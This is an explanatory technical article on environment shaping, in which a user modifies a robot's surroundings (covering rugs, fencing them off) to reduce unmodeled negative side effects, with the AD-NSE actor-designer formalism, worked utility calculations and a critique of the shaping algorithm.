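# Environment shaping: changing the surroundings to reduce an agent's negative side effects

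## What environment shaping is and which side effects it is for

Environment shaping means making small changes to an autonomous agent's surroundings to reduce the unwanted side effects of its work. The stock example is a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. A rug lies on the shortest route, and the robot dirties it because its model of the room doesn't include rugs or dirt. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, proposed that the user cover the rug with a protective sheet instead of trying to teach the robot a detour or having an engineer reprogram it. The robot then takes the same route just as quickly, and the rug stays clean. Removing the rug or moving it out of the robot's path would also work.

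### How the robot comes to dirty the rug

The robot plans with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for choosing actions one after another when their results are uncertain. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states, where a state is one situation as the model records it.
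- A is the set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less (some versions leave it out).

"Markov" refers to the assumption in T that what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the agent got there.

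A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. Without discounting, its value from a state s is

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over all the states s′ that could come next. In words, the value is the reward for the next action plus the value of wherever that action may lead, with each outcome weighted by its probability. An optimal policy is one whose value is as high as possible.

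The box-pushing robot's state is ⟨x, y, b⟩, where x and y give its position and b records whether it is pushing the box. Each action takes one unit of time, which counts as a reward of −1. If the route over the rug takes ten moves and the route around it takes fourteen, the routes are worth −10 and −14, and the optimal policy crosses the rug. If somebody took the rug away, the robot would have the same states and rewards and would compute the same policy.

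The features in a model are called its state representation, and engineers normally choose them with the task in mind. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that the model contains everything the robot needs for its assigned task and leaves out unrelated details. This makes computation easier. More fundamentally, models are incomplete because any action has a great many effects, and nobody can write down a penalty for every bad one. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, treats side effects as a version of the "frame problem", an old difficulty in artificial intelligence about describing what an action does and does not change.

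### What counts as a negative side effect

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) adds that these effects are "unmodeled", which excludes undesired effects that the agent's model already accounts for. For example, if a robot's model included a penalty for dirtying a rug, and the robot crossed the rug anyway because the time saved outweighed the penalty, the dirt would not be a negative side effect under the 2022 definition.

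The 2022 article also gives a formal version. A trajectory ζ is one run of the agent, written as a list of states and the actions taken in them, and N(ζ, E) is the probability that the side effect occurs when the agent follows ζ in environment E. Environment shaping can deal with side effects that appear directly after a single action, like the dirt on the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues call these Markovian. Shaping can also deal with side effects that depend on a whole trajectory, as when a robot wears a mark into a floor only by passing the same spot many times.

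N depends on both ζ and E, so changing either one can reduce it. Most research on side effects has tried to change ζ by getting the agent to behave differently.

How bad a side effect is depends on who has to live with it. The 2022 article therefore defines the penalty as a function of the user's tolerance, the trajectory and the environment, so two households may assign quite different penalties to the same dirty rug. This is another reason engineers cannot decide in advance how bad a side effect is.

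A negative side effect differs from a failure at the task. A robot that delivers a box but leaves a dirty rug behind has completed its task with a side effect, while one that never delivers the box has failed. The survey on incomplete knowledge excludes system failure and harm from deliberate attacks. The boundary isn't sharp, though, because the survey also allows for side effects that stop the agent from completing its task. It describes these as relatively easy to identify, and most research concerns side effects that leave the agent able to complete its task. Environment shaping also addresses this second kind, and assumes throughout that the agent can still finish its job.

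Researchers disagree more about whether a side effect shows that the agent has the wrong goal. In an early and influential statement of the problem, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase of water in its path while moving a box across a room. They blame the objective function, the formula that scores the robot's behaviour, because a function that covers only one aspect of the surroundings amounts to indifference about everything else. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues agree that agents with misaligned goals are more likely to produce side effects, but deny that a side effect proves misalignment. They give the example of self-driving cars in Boston that were programmed not to hit obstacles and stopped for seagulls that would not move. The goal was sound, but the cars didn't know that they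 could edge forward to startle the birds. Engineers later added this knowledge.

The rug is a better example than the seagulls, because a car that cannot get past a bird is close to failing at its task, while getting the box across the room quickly is exactly what the user wants. The problem can be correctly described either as a reward function with no penalty for dirt or as a state representation with no entry for rugs. Anand and Saisubramanian concentrate on side effects that come from an incomplete reward function. The choice of description matters mainly for the remedy, because a penalty for pushing boxes over rugs requires the agent to have some way to tell where the rugs are.

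### Avoidable and unavoidable side effects

A side effect is avoidable in an environment if at least one policy completes the task there with no chance of causing it. Formally, N(ζ, E) must be zero for every trajectory ζ the policy can produce. If no such policy exists, the side effect is unavoidable. If there is one rug in the middle of the room, the robot can go around it, so dirtying the rug is avoidable. If rug covers the entire floor, every route dirties it, and neither teaching the robot nor replanning can prevent that.

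The definition counts a side effect as avoidable only if some policy brings its probability to zero, which is stricter than everyday usage. If the only rug-free route runs right along the edge of the rug and the robot occasionally slips sideways, dirtying the rug counts as unavoidable even if it would rarely happen. The definition is looser than everyday usage in that it doesn't limit how much avoiding the side effect may slow or otherwise hinder the task. A detour that takes ten times as long still makes the side effect avoidable, although, according to the 2022 article, a user might well prefer some dirt on the rug to waiting that long. An avoidable side effect can therefore persist because nobody is willing to accept the drawbacks of avoiding it.

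Whether a side effect is avoidable also depends on which actions the agent has. The survey gives splashing from puddles as an unavoidable side effect when every road to the destination has puddles on it. In the 2022 article's driving simulation, the car can always slow down, and Saisubramanian and colleagues conclude that the simulation contains no unavoidable side effects. The two statements are compatible because the survey's example leaves out driving slowly as an option.

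For environment shaping, the most important feature of the definition is that it refers to one particular environment, so a side effect is "unavoidable" only with the room as it stands. If someone lays a protective sheet over the fully carpeted floor, or over the strip the robot uses, there is a policy that does the task without dirtying anything, even though the robot has gained no new ability. Shaping can thus remove side effects that no method can remove by changing only the agent's behaviour, provided somebody is able to make the necessary change.

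### The proposal and its scope

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, then both at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, submitted their paper as a preprint on 13 February 2021. A three-page extended abstract with the same title appeared that May at the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems. In May 2022, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published their longer article on side effects in the open world, written with Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research. The article presents environment shaping as complementary to a second method, in which the agent learns a penalty for side effects from human feedback or its own exploration.

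The 2021 conference poster by Saisubramanian and Zilberstein defines environment shaping as "applying modest modifications to the current environment to make it more agent-friendly" and to minimize the occurrence of negative side effects. The extended abstract uses "simple" instead of "modest". Neither defines how small a modification must be, so in practice the user sets the limit by deciding which modifications are available. One example from the papers is moving a table and removing a rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that people have already arranged their surroundings largely to suit themselves and will not want drastic changes. They also rule out changes to the agent's starting point or goal, since those would alter the task. The user usually makes the modifications, though the formal model allows another machine to do so.

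The 2021 extended abstract cites work by Jette Randløv from 2000, in which changes to the environment sped up an agent's learning. Environment shaping, as the term is used here, changes the surroundings of an agent that is already at work.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein motivate environment shaping with three problems they see in the usual remedy, which is to collect feedback about side effects and update the agent's model. First, the side effect may depend on features that the agent's state representation does not contain. Second, extensive changes to the model take substantial resources and will probably require exhaustive testing before the agent can be redeployed. Third, updating the model does not help when the side effects are unavoidable.

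Environment shaping is meant for side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. In the survey's examples, a self-driving car that fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals has a safety-critical problem, while one that splashes a pedestrian probably wouldn't need to be taken off the road. Environment shaping puts the task first and reduces side effects only as far as the task allows, which would be the wrong priority if lives were at stake. It also responds to what the agent does, so somebody has to watch the agent and work out what damage it causes before changing anything. Waiting for that is acceptable when the damage is a dirty rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues conjecture, without giving a count, that many side effects are bad enough to need attention but not bad enough to suspend the service.

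The method is also meant for side effects that are discovered only after deployment. Manufacturers sell the same machine to very different homes, and a design choice that was harmless in testing can cause problems in some of them. In one case from the survey, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and sucked it in. The survey says this problem emerged only once the product was in use in Asia. By then the user, rather than the engineer, is present to see what the machine does.

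Finally, the agent should perform the same task many times. Repetition makes the effort worthwhile, because a user who lays one protective sheet can benefit from it over hundreds of deliveries. A permanent change that suits one task may also interfere with another or cause a new side effect, and the 2022 article avoids this difficulty by assuming a single repeated task. It also assumes that the side effects are deterministic, meaning that certain actions in certain states always cause them.

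Even within this class, the user needs some control over the surroundings, such as a householder's ability to move a rug. A passenger in a self-driving car cannot fill a pothole, so shaping is not an option there. According to the survey, shaping is also unsuitable when the agent's model and policy change often, since a room arranged for the agent's current route may not suit a later one.

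## The two-party model: an agent that plans and a person who rearranges

Environment shaping involves two parties. The actor is the agent that plans and carries out the assigned task, such as the box-pushing robot, and it does not know about its side effects. The designer is whoever judges those side effects and rearranges the surroundings, usually the user rather than the engineer who built the robot. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein formulate this as an optimization problem called the "actor-designer framework to mitigate negative side effects" (AD-NSE). Each party has its own objective, and neither has access to the other's model.

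### The parts of the problem

An AD-NSE problem is a tuple with six parts, ⟨E₀, ℰ, M_a, M_d, δ_A, δ_D⟩:

- E₀ is the initial configuration, which is the environment as the designer finds it.
- ℰ is the finite set of configurations that the designer could turn E₀ into.
- M_a is the actor's Markov decision process, ⟨S, A, T, R, s₀, s_G⟩. It has the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards described earlier, plus a start state s₀ and a goal state s_G.
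- M_d is the designer's model.
- δ_A is the slack, the most task performance the actor may lose, compared with the best it could do in E₀.
- δ_D is the tolerance. If the side-effect penalty is no higher than this, the designer leaves the environment alone.

The designer's model is itself a tuple, ⟨Ω, Ψ, C, N⟩:

- Ω is the finite set of available modifications. One of them, written ∅, is to change nothing.
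- Ψ(E, ω) is the configuration that results from applying modification ω to configuration E.
- C(E, ω) is the cost of applying ω to E. Changing nothing costs 0.
- N(π, E) is the penalty for the side effects that policy π causes in configuration E.

From here on, N is a penalty (written R_N in the 2022 article), not the probability it was in the formal definition of a side effect. To calculate it, the designer has to match the actor's states to places in the real room. For example, the robot's state might record only that it is at position (4, 7) and pushing a box, so the designer has to add that there is a rug at (4, 7). Saisubramanian and Zilberstein include this matching in the definition of N.

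The user's attitude to side effects affects the size of the penalty and also sets δ_D, the amount of penalty that isn't worth doing anything about.

### What each party tries to achieve

The actor looks for the policy π with the highest value for its task in the current configuration:

maximize V^π(s₀ | E)

V is the same value function as before, and E shows that the value depends on how the room is arranged. This objective does not include side effects. Whenever the designer changes the room, the actor computes a new optimal policy.

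The new policy may be worse for the task, for instance because a barrier now stands across the shortest route. The slack limits how much worse it may be. If V*(s₀ | E₀) is the best value in the original room, a policy π′ in a modified room E′ is acceptable only if

V*(s₀ | E₀) − V^π′(s₀ | E′) ≤ δ_A

If a change lengthens the robot's best route from ten moves to fourteen, the loss is 4, and the change is acceptable only if δ_A is at least 4. With a slack of 0, the designer cannot lengthen the route at all. A change that shortens the route is always acceptable, because the loss is measured against the original room.

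Without such a limit, the designer could get rid of side effects by making the task impossible. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a related problem, arranging a room so that people find a robot's behaviour easy to understand. A robot locked in a cage behaves exactly as everyone expects, but it can't reach its goals.

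Slack works differently here than in the feedback method of Saisubramanian and colleagues. In that method, the agent uses its slack to choose a slower route that reduces side effects. In environment shaping, the actor does not know which routes have side effects. It always takes the best route for its task, and the slack only determines whether that route is still good enough.

The designer starts by estimating N(π, E), the penalty for what the actor currently does. If this is no higher than δ_D, there is nothing to do. Otherwise the designer picks the modification with the highest utility:

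U_π(ω) = N(π, E) − N(π, Ψ(E, ω)) − C(E, ω)

The utility of a modification is the reduction in penalty minus the cost of the change. Doing nothing has a utility of 0, so the designer never chooses a modification whose cost exceeds the reduction in penalty. If that is true of every modification on the list, the designer leaves the room alone, even when the penalty exceeds the tolerance.

The subscript π indicates that the designer holds the actor's policy fixed while comparing modifications, estimating how much damage the robot would do if it kept behaving as it does now in the changed room. This is an approximation, since the robot will re-plan and may behave differently. It is about the best the designer can do at this stage, because working out the new policy would require the robot's model.

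### Why the task comes first and the designer moves second

Saisubramanian and colleagues rank the actor's objectives, so that it deals with the task first and reduces side effects only within the slack. A more obvious approach would be to give the actor a single objective, its reward minus some multiple of the side-effect penalty. They argue against this when they set out the feedback method, because the time needed to push a box and the cost of cleaning a rug may have different units. Somebody would also have to tune the multiple, and the result might come with no guarantee about how well the actor does its task.

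Environment shaping keeps this ranking but assigns the two objectives to different parties. The user can set any limit on the loss of task performance by choosing δ_A, which is measured in the same units as task performance.

The priority of the task also explains why the designer responds to the actor's policy. A household may contain several rugs, with perhaps only one on the robot's route. A designer who acted first would have to guess which one, and might cover rugs the robot never touches. Once the actor has planned, the designer can see where the damage would occur and ignore everything else.

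Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also describe the exchange as a game. The designer chooses a best response to the actor's current policy, and the actor then adopts a policy that is a best response to the new room. The game has incomplete information because the actor doesn't know what the designer is trying to prevent, and the designer doesn't know how a modification will affect the actor's policy until the actor re-plans.

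### What the two parties share

The actor and the designer exchange two things. The first is the configuration file, such as a map of the room. After moving a table or putting up a barrier, the designer updates the file, and the actor plans with the new version. The actor thus learns about the change without anyone explaining the reason for it.

The other is a set of sample trajectories, D = {τ₁, τ₂, …, τₙ}. Each trajectory is one complete run from start to goal under the actor's current policy. The actor provides samples instead of the whole policy because a policy for a large problem is hard to write down compactly. In the simulated box-pushing task, the room is a 15-by-15 grid and the robot is either pushing the box or not, which gives 450 states. A list of 450 actions, one per state, is manageable, but every extra yes-or-no feature in the state doubles the length of the list.

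Neither party sees the other's model. The actor never learns the penalties or costs, and the designer never learns the actor's rewards or transition probabilities. The designer does know the task, having assigned it, and has a general idea of what the actor can do.

The designer recovers the policy from the trajectories by making a table that lists each sampled state with the action the actor took there. Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that the policy is deterministic, meaning that the actor always takes the same action in the same state. One observation of a state is therefore enough to fill in its entry. If the samples include every state the actor can reach under its policy, the table contains everything the designer needs to calculate the penalty.

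The samples may miss some of these states, because the results of actions are uncertain even when the policy is not. In the simulation, each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot may slide to the right. Suppose a slide takes the robot onto a particular square in one run out of ten. A designer who watches five runs has a 59% chance of never seeing the robot there, and one who watches twenty has a 12% chance. If a vase is next to that square, the designer who stopped at five runs will probably underestimate the penalty.

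### The rug example in numbers

Suppose the robot's shortest route is 10 moves long and crosses 3 squares of a 12-square rug. This layout is invented, but the penalty and modification costs come from the box-pushing simulations in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*. Pushing the box over the rug carries a penalty of 5, removing a rug has a cost of 0.4 per unit of area, and most other changes have a cost of 0.2 per unit. If we count the penalty once for each square of rug crossed, N(π, E₀) = 3 × 5 = 15.

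The designer can change the room in three ways: cover the whole rug with a protective sheet, remove the rug, or put up a fence 6 units long that keeps the robot off it. Each would reduce the penalty for dirtying the rug to 0.

| Modification | Cost C | Penalty afterwards | Utility U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Cover the rug | 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 | 0 | 12.6 |
| Remove the rug | 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 | 0 | 10.2 |
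| Fence off the rug | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | 0 | 13.8 |

The fence has the highest utility because all three changes prevent the same damage and it is the cheapest. It is also the only one that makes the robot take another route. Covering or removing the rug is a policy-preserving modification because it leaves the actor's policy unchanged. In the simulations, too, blocking access was the only kind of change to the room that was not policy-preserving.

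If the way around the fence takes 14 moves, every delivery becomes 4 moves longer. The utility formula has no term for these extra moves. They affect the choice only through the slack, which rules out the fence if δ_A is below 4. A user who would accept a delay of 4 moves but would much prefer no delay cannot express this in U. The sheet is probably the better choice for such a user, even though its utility is 1.2 lower.

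Holding the policy fixed can also mislead the designer about the fence. Suppose the 14-move route goes past a vase and the robot knocks it over, which carries a penalty of 5 in the simulations. The real benefit of the fence is then 15 − 5 − 1.2 = 8.8, lower than for either of the other changes. The designer discovers this only after trying the fence and watching the robot's new route. Covering the rug carries no such risk, because the robot keeps doing exactly what the designer has already observed.

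### Repeated runs and several actors

The table compares the penalty from a single delivery with a cost that the designer pays only once. This overstates the cost of the modifications if the robot makes many deliveries, so Saisubramanian and Zilberstein allow the designer to spread a cost C over n runs, at C/n per run. Over ten deliveries, covering the rug costs 0.24 per delivery, for a utility of 14.76; removing it costs 0.48, for a utility of 14.52; and fencing it off costs 0.12, for a utility of 14.88. Fencing off the rug still comes first, but its lead over covering it has shrunk from 1.2 to 0.12. The robot's detour doesn't shrink, because it takes 4 extra moves on every delivery.

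Kulkarni and colleagues studied the same trade-off between a one-time expense and a recurring problem. In their example, a restaurant robot cannot pass between two tables and has to go around them. The customers don't know this and find its route strange. The restaurant could put up barriers to make the obstruction obvious, but their cost is high compared with one customer's puzzlement. The best plan was to build nothing when the robot served each customer only once, but the barriers became worthwhile when it could serve each customer up to ten times.

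Their work also includes a result that is relevant to the fence. In a simulated delivery problem, the changes that made the robot easier to understand also made its plans longer. The planner chose such changes when the robot would operate for a short time, but none when it would repeat its tasks fifty times, because the extra effort would then outweigh the benefit. Kulkarni and colleagues could detect this because they counted the robot's effort in the same sum as everything else. AD-NSE leaves that effort out of the designer's utility, so a modification that is easy to make but slows the robot can only look better the longer it is used.

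Dividing C by n also assumes that each run causes the same penalty, which is reasonable if somebody cleans the rug after every delivery. Otherwise, the tenth crossing may add little dirt to an already filthy rug, and U will overstate the benefit of protecting it. Kulkarni and colleagues allow for a similar effect by assuming that people gradually stop being surprised. With the discount they use in the restaurant example, ten repetitions count as about six and a half.

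The formula for several actors works in much the same way. If K actors with policies π₁, …, π_K use one environment, the designer adds up the reductions in penalty and subtracts the cost once:

U(ω) = Σ [N(π_i, E) − N(π_i, Ψ(E, ω))] − C(E, ω)

where the sum runs over i = 1, …, K. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein assume that the actors have the same abilities, kind of task and model, and differ only in where they start and where they are going. All of them re-plan after a change, and the slack condition has to hold for each one. Their example is a fleet of self-driving cars on a road with potholes, where the designer is the authority that manages the road. They suggest that lowering the speed limit may be the best choice on a quiet road, whereas filling the potholes helps every car on a busy one.

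With the values from their simulations, the formula doesn't necessarily produce this switch. Driving fast over a shallow pothole carries a penalty of 2, filling the pothole has a cost of 2, and a lower speed limit has a cost of 0.5 per pothole. If either measure removes the whole penalty for K cars, filling has a utility of 2K − 2 and the speed limit has a utility of 2K − 0.5, which is higher by 1.5 for any number of cars. Filling would have the higher utility on a busy road if slow cars still incurred some of the penalty, or if U included the drivers' lost time. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein mention that a designer could estimate utility in more complex ways, and counting lost time seems the most useful addition.

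### How realistic the assumptions are

To subtract C from N, the designer has to express the cost of a modification in the same units as the side-effect penalty. This is slightly at odds with the argument for ranking the objectives, which was partly that time and dirt have different units. Dirt and an afternoon spent moving furniture have different units too, but one person can usually compare them because the user suffers both. The user still has to put numbers on them, and those numbers affect which modifications are worth making. If the penalty per square of rug were 1 instead of 5, N would be 3, and the utilities of covering, removing and fencing would be 0.6, −1.8 and 1.8. Removing the rug would then be worse than doing nothing. The order of the three modifications stays the same only because they all prevent the same amount of damage.

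The two burdens are harder to compare when they fall on different people. For example, a road authority pays to fill a pothole, while passengers feel the bump if it is left unfilled. The model does not specify how to weigh one burden against the other.

The model also takes the list of modifications, Ω, as given. Saisubramanian and colleagues justify this by saying that the user typically controls the list and bases it on the side effects they want to prevent. The list can easily omit the best option, though. In the rug example, the robot crosses only 3 of the 12 squares. A narrow sheet over those 3 squares would cost 0.6 and have a utility of 14.4, higher than anything in the table, and it wouldn't slow the robot down. (A robot that sometimes slides sideways would need a wider strip.) But the designer can't choose this sheet because it isn't in the original Ω. Ω must also include any combination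 as a single modification. If the robot crossed a rug and knocked over a vase, the designer could both cover the rug and move the vase only if Ω contained that pair. Saisubramanian and colleagues name the automatic discovery of useful modifications as future work.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also assume that the list contains only changes the designer is able to make. They acknowledge that some changes require specific skills and that their approach "does not model the designer's competency". A higher cost C could represent some lack of skill, such as the extra time an inexperienced person needs, but not a job done badly, because Ψ(E, ω) always gives the intended configuration. The model therefore leaves out a sheet that slips off the rug after two deliveries, although this seems a likely way for shaping to fail in a real home. It also leaves out a user who moves the table and forgets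 to update the map.

Finally, the designer has to predict the actor. Saisubramanian and colleagues list this as a limitation, and say that in practice the designer would need some insight into the agent's behaviour to predict its policy with confidence. Experiments suggest that people find it difficult to learn a policy from examples. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, showed 147 people recruited online examples of what an agent did in various states, then asked them to predict its actions in nine states they had not seen. They were right 37–38% of the time in a grid world similar to the box-pushing room, where random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and 33–45% of the time in a simulator of HIV treatment, where it would be right 25% of the time.

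In the grid world, people who described working out the agent's goal and then its route were right 66% of the time, while those who described copying its action from similar-looking states were right only 27% of the time. The groups had just 20 and 11 members, so the exact figures are uncertain. The difference is encouraging for environment shaping, because a user who assigned the task already knows the goal, which the participants had to infer. But knowing the goal isn't always enough to predict the route. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) points out that several reward functions can lead to the same optimal behaviour. For example, if a robot has always crossed an open floor, a user can't tell from its past behaviour whether it would squeeze past a fence or take the long way around.

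Some modifications require the designer to predict more of the robot's behavior than others. To cover a rug, the designer only has to know that the robot drives over it, and can learn that by watching. But when a change forces the robot onto a new route, the designer has to predict what it will do in states nobody has seen, which Lage and colleagues found people to be poor at. The model reduces this difficulty by having the actor re-plan and provide new trajectories after each trial change, so the designer can check the prediction before making the change permanent.

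## The shaping algorithm and what it guarantees

The shaping algorithm alternates between two phases. In the planning phase, the actor computes its policy and provides sample trajectories. In the shaping phase, the designer estimates the penalty and, if it is too high, picks a modification to try. The phases repeat until the penalty is low enough or the designer has no modifications left worth trying.

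### The steps

Saisubramanian and colleagues give the algorithm in 19 lines. Its inputs are the AD-NSE problem, the number d of trajectories the actor provides each time, and a budget b, which is the most modifications the designer is willing to try. The algorithm tracks two configurations, where E is the room under examination and E* is the room with the lowest penalty, n, so far. Both start as the original room E₀, and n starts at infinity.

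1. The actor plans for E₀ and provides d trajectories.
2. The designer draws up a list of modifications to consider. This is the whole of Ω if the budget allows it, and a shorter list otherwise.
3. The designer reconstructs the actor's policy from the trajectories and estimates its penalty in E.
4. If this penalty is lower than n, E becomes the new E*, and n becomes its penalty.
5. If the penalty is no higher than the tolerance δ_D, the algorithm stops.
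6. Otherwise, the designer calculates the utility of everything on the list and picks the modification with the highest, ω*. If ω* is ∅ (change nothing), the algorithm stops.
7. The designer crosses ω* off the list and applies it, tentatively, to the original room E₀.
8. The actor plans for the changed room. If it can't reach its goal within the slack δ_A, it returns no trajectories and the designer undoes the change. Otherwise, the changed room becomes E, and the new trajectories replace the old ones.
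9. The algorithm goes back to step 3, unless the list is empty.

Whenever it stops, the algorithm returns E*.

Every trial starts from E₀, so modifications never accumulate. If the designer tries a fence and then a sheet, the room in the second trial has a sheet but no fence. A combination therefore has to be on the list as a separate modification. Testing a modification again would produce the same room, and the actor would compute the same optimal policy, so the designer needs to test each one only once.

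Saisubramanian and colleagues give three stopping conditions: the penalty is within the tolerance, the designer has tested every modification, or changing nothing has the highest utility. In the listing, the second condition reduces to the third. The algorithm stops as soon as it picks ∅, so it never removes ∅ from the list, and ∅ is the only choice left once the designer has tried everything else. Keeping ∅ in the list matters because the algorithm evaluates each trial on the next pass, in steps 3 and 4. If the list could become empty, the algorithm would stop before evaluating the last modification.

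The actor plans from the configuration file, so a designer who can judge the damage from planned trajectories could run a trial without moving furniture, by editing the map, looking at the new routes and then restoring the old map. A designer who has to watch the robot at work would need to rearrange the room for each trial. Either way, the actor has to solve its whole planning problem again every time, which Saisubramanian and colleagues say can take a lot of computation if its model is large.

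### The rug example, traced

In the earlier example, the robot's 10-move route crosses three squares of rug, for a penalty of 15. The fence has a utility of 13.8, the protective sheet 12.6 and removing the rug 10.2. Suppose the designer tolerates no dirt (δ_D = 0) and the actor may lose at most 2.5 moves (δ_A = 2.5).

| Pass | Room examined | Penalty | Modification tried | Actor's best route | Outcome |
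|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 15 | Fence | 14 moves | Loss of 4 exceeds the slack; fence undone |
| 2 | Original | 15 | Sheet | 10 moves | No loss; sheet stays for now |
| 3 | Rug covered | 0 | None | 10 moves | Penalty within tolerance; stop |

The algorithm returns the room with the covered rug. The failed trial did no lasting harm, and the designer never had to test removing the rug.

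Raising the slack to 5 makes the result worse. The designer again tries the fence first, but the actor now accepts the 14-move route because the loss of 4 is within the slack. The penalty falls to 0, so the algorithm stops with the fence in place. Every delivery takes 4 moves longer than necessary, since the sheet would have kept the rug just as clean without slowing the robot.

This happens because U has no term for the moves the actor loses within the slack. Testing the sheet as well wouldn't help, since step 4 replaces the best room only if the new penalty is lower, and both are 0.

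The designer already has the trajectories from start to goal, which show that the robot takes 14 moves with the fence and 10 with the sheet. The algorithm could test the remaining modifications and, when several rooms have equal penalties, choose the one with the shortest route. A user could also get most of the benefit without changing the algorithm, by running it first with a slack of 0 and increasing the slack only if the penalty stays too high.

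### The utility and the trial refer to different rooms

Steps 6 and 7 aren't quite consistent. The utility formula uses Ψ(E, ω), so it scores each modification as an addition to the current room, E. Step 7 then applies the chosen modification to the original room, giving Ψ(E₀, ω*). The two agree while E is still E₀, as it was for both trials in the table. They can differ once a modification has passed the slack test but left the penalty above the tolerance.

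For example, suppose again that the robot knocks over a vase on its way around the fence, for a penalty of 5, and that the slack is 5. The fence lowers the penalty from 15 to 5, so the algorithm records the fenced room as the best so far and looks for a better one. But the robot no longer goes near the rug, so adding a sheet to the fenced room would not reduce the penalty, and the sheet's utility is 5 − 5 − 2.4 = −2.4. Removing the rug has a utility of −4.8. Changing nothing has a utility of 0, so the algorithm stops and returns the fenced room, with its penalty of 5. If the designer had tried the sheet in the original room, as step 7 would have done, the penalty would have been 0.

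The extended abstract of *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* calls the output "an NSE-minimizing configuration of the environment" (NSE stands for negative side effects). In this example, the output doesn't minimize them, even though the sheet was on the list and well worth its cost.

The algorithm does find the sheet if the list also includes moving the vase, at a cost of 1. In the fenced room, moving the vase has a utility of 5 − 0 − 1 = 4, so the designer tries it next. Step 7 applies it to the original room, which has no fence, so the robot dirties the rug again. This brings the penalty back to 15 and the sheet's utility back to 12.6, so the designer tries the sheet and succeeds.

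The mismatch matters less if every modification on the list is policy-preserving, because the designer is then right to hold the policy fixed and the first modification tried has the highest utility available. The mismatch causes problems with changes like the fence, whose effects the designer can't foresee.

The simplest repair would be to score every modification against the original room and the actor's original policy. The designer would calculate the utilities once and work down the list, trying the sheet straight after the fence. But scoring additions to the current room tells the designer whether a further reduction in the penalty justifies its cost. The algorithm selects E* by penalty alone, so without that check it might replace a cheap sheet that leaves a penalty of 0.5 with a very expensive one that leaves none. The repaired version should therefore select E* by the utility each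 room turned out to have.

### Limiting the number of trials

The designer calculates a utility for every modification but tries only the one with the highest utility, so most are never tried. In the worst case, however, the designer has to try every modification in Ω. This can happen when many modifications have the same cost and produce nearly the same room, such as a dozen slightly different positions for a sheet.

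If Ω contains more modifications than the budget b allows, a second, shorter algorithm prunes the list before the first trial. It compares modifications in pairs. When two produce similar rooms, it drops the one with the higher cost, and it stops when b are left. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this a greedy approach, meaning that it makes each decision immediately and never revisits it.

To measure how similar two rooms are, they suggest the Jaccard distance, among other measures. If A and B are sets of facts describing the two rooms, the distance is

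1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the share of all the facts that apply to only one of the rooms. It is 0 for identical rooms and 1 for rooms with nothing in common. The algorithm treats two rooms as similar if their distance is no more than a threshold ε.

Rooms that look alike can have quite different side effects. Suppose one sheet covers all three squares of rug on the robot's route and another covers only two of them. At 0.2 per square, they cost 0.6 and 0.4. If the description of the room has 30 other entries, the resulting rooms differ in one entry out of 33, a distance of about 0.03. With ε = 0.05, the algorithm treats them as similar and drops the higher-cost sheet. But that sheet has a utility of 14.4 and leaves no dirt, while the two-square sheet has a utility of 9.6 and leaves a penalty of 5. Dropping the modification with the lower utility would avoid this mistake, and the designer has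 the information needed to calculate both utilities.

The listing also compares modifications with ∅, which belongs to Ω and has zero cost. The room with the three-square sheet differs from the original room in 3 of 33 entries, a distance of about 0.09. With ε = 0.1, the algorithm would drop the sheet in favour of doing nothing. Followed literally, it removes the smallest changes first, which is the opposite of what environment shaping is meant to do. An implementation should leave ∅ out of the comparisons. It should also specify what happens when no similar pairs remain but the list is still longer than b, because the listing doesn't return a list in that case. One solution would be to raise ε and start again.

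Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a smaller budget saves the user time but removes any guarantee of finding the modification with the highest utility.

### Admissible, proper and robust shaping

Saisubramanian and colleagues define three standards for the result of shaping:

- Shaping is admissible if the actor can complete its task within the slack and the penalty is no higher than in E₀.
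- Shaping is proper if it is admissible and the penalty is no higher than the designer's tolerance δ_D.
- Shaping is robust if *every* policy within the slack has a penalty no higher than δ_D, and not just the policy the actor currently follows.

The two-square sheet is admissible because it cuts the penalty from 15 to 5 and doesn't affect the robot's route. It isn't proper if the designer tolerates no dirt. Moving the rug to a corner that the robot doesn't visit is proper because the penalty falls to 0. But if the slack is 2.5 and a 12-move route passes through that corner, the robot may follow a policy that dirties the rug, so moving the rug isn't robust. Covering the whole rug is robust because the box can't touch the rug whichever way the robot goes.

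The actor in this model always follows an optimal policy, but robustness to other policies is useful when the actor is less predictable than the model assumes, for instance because it plans only approximately or because a software update changes how it chooses between equally good routes. Robustness also has to apply to every side effect the designer cares about, so covering the rug isn't enough if a vase stands beside some route within the slack.

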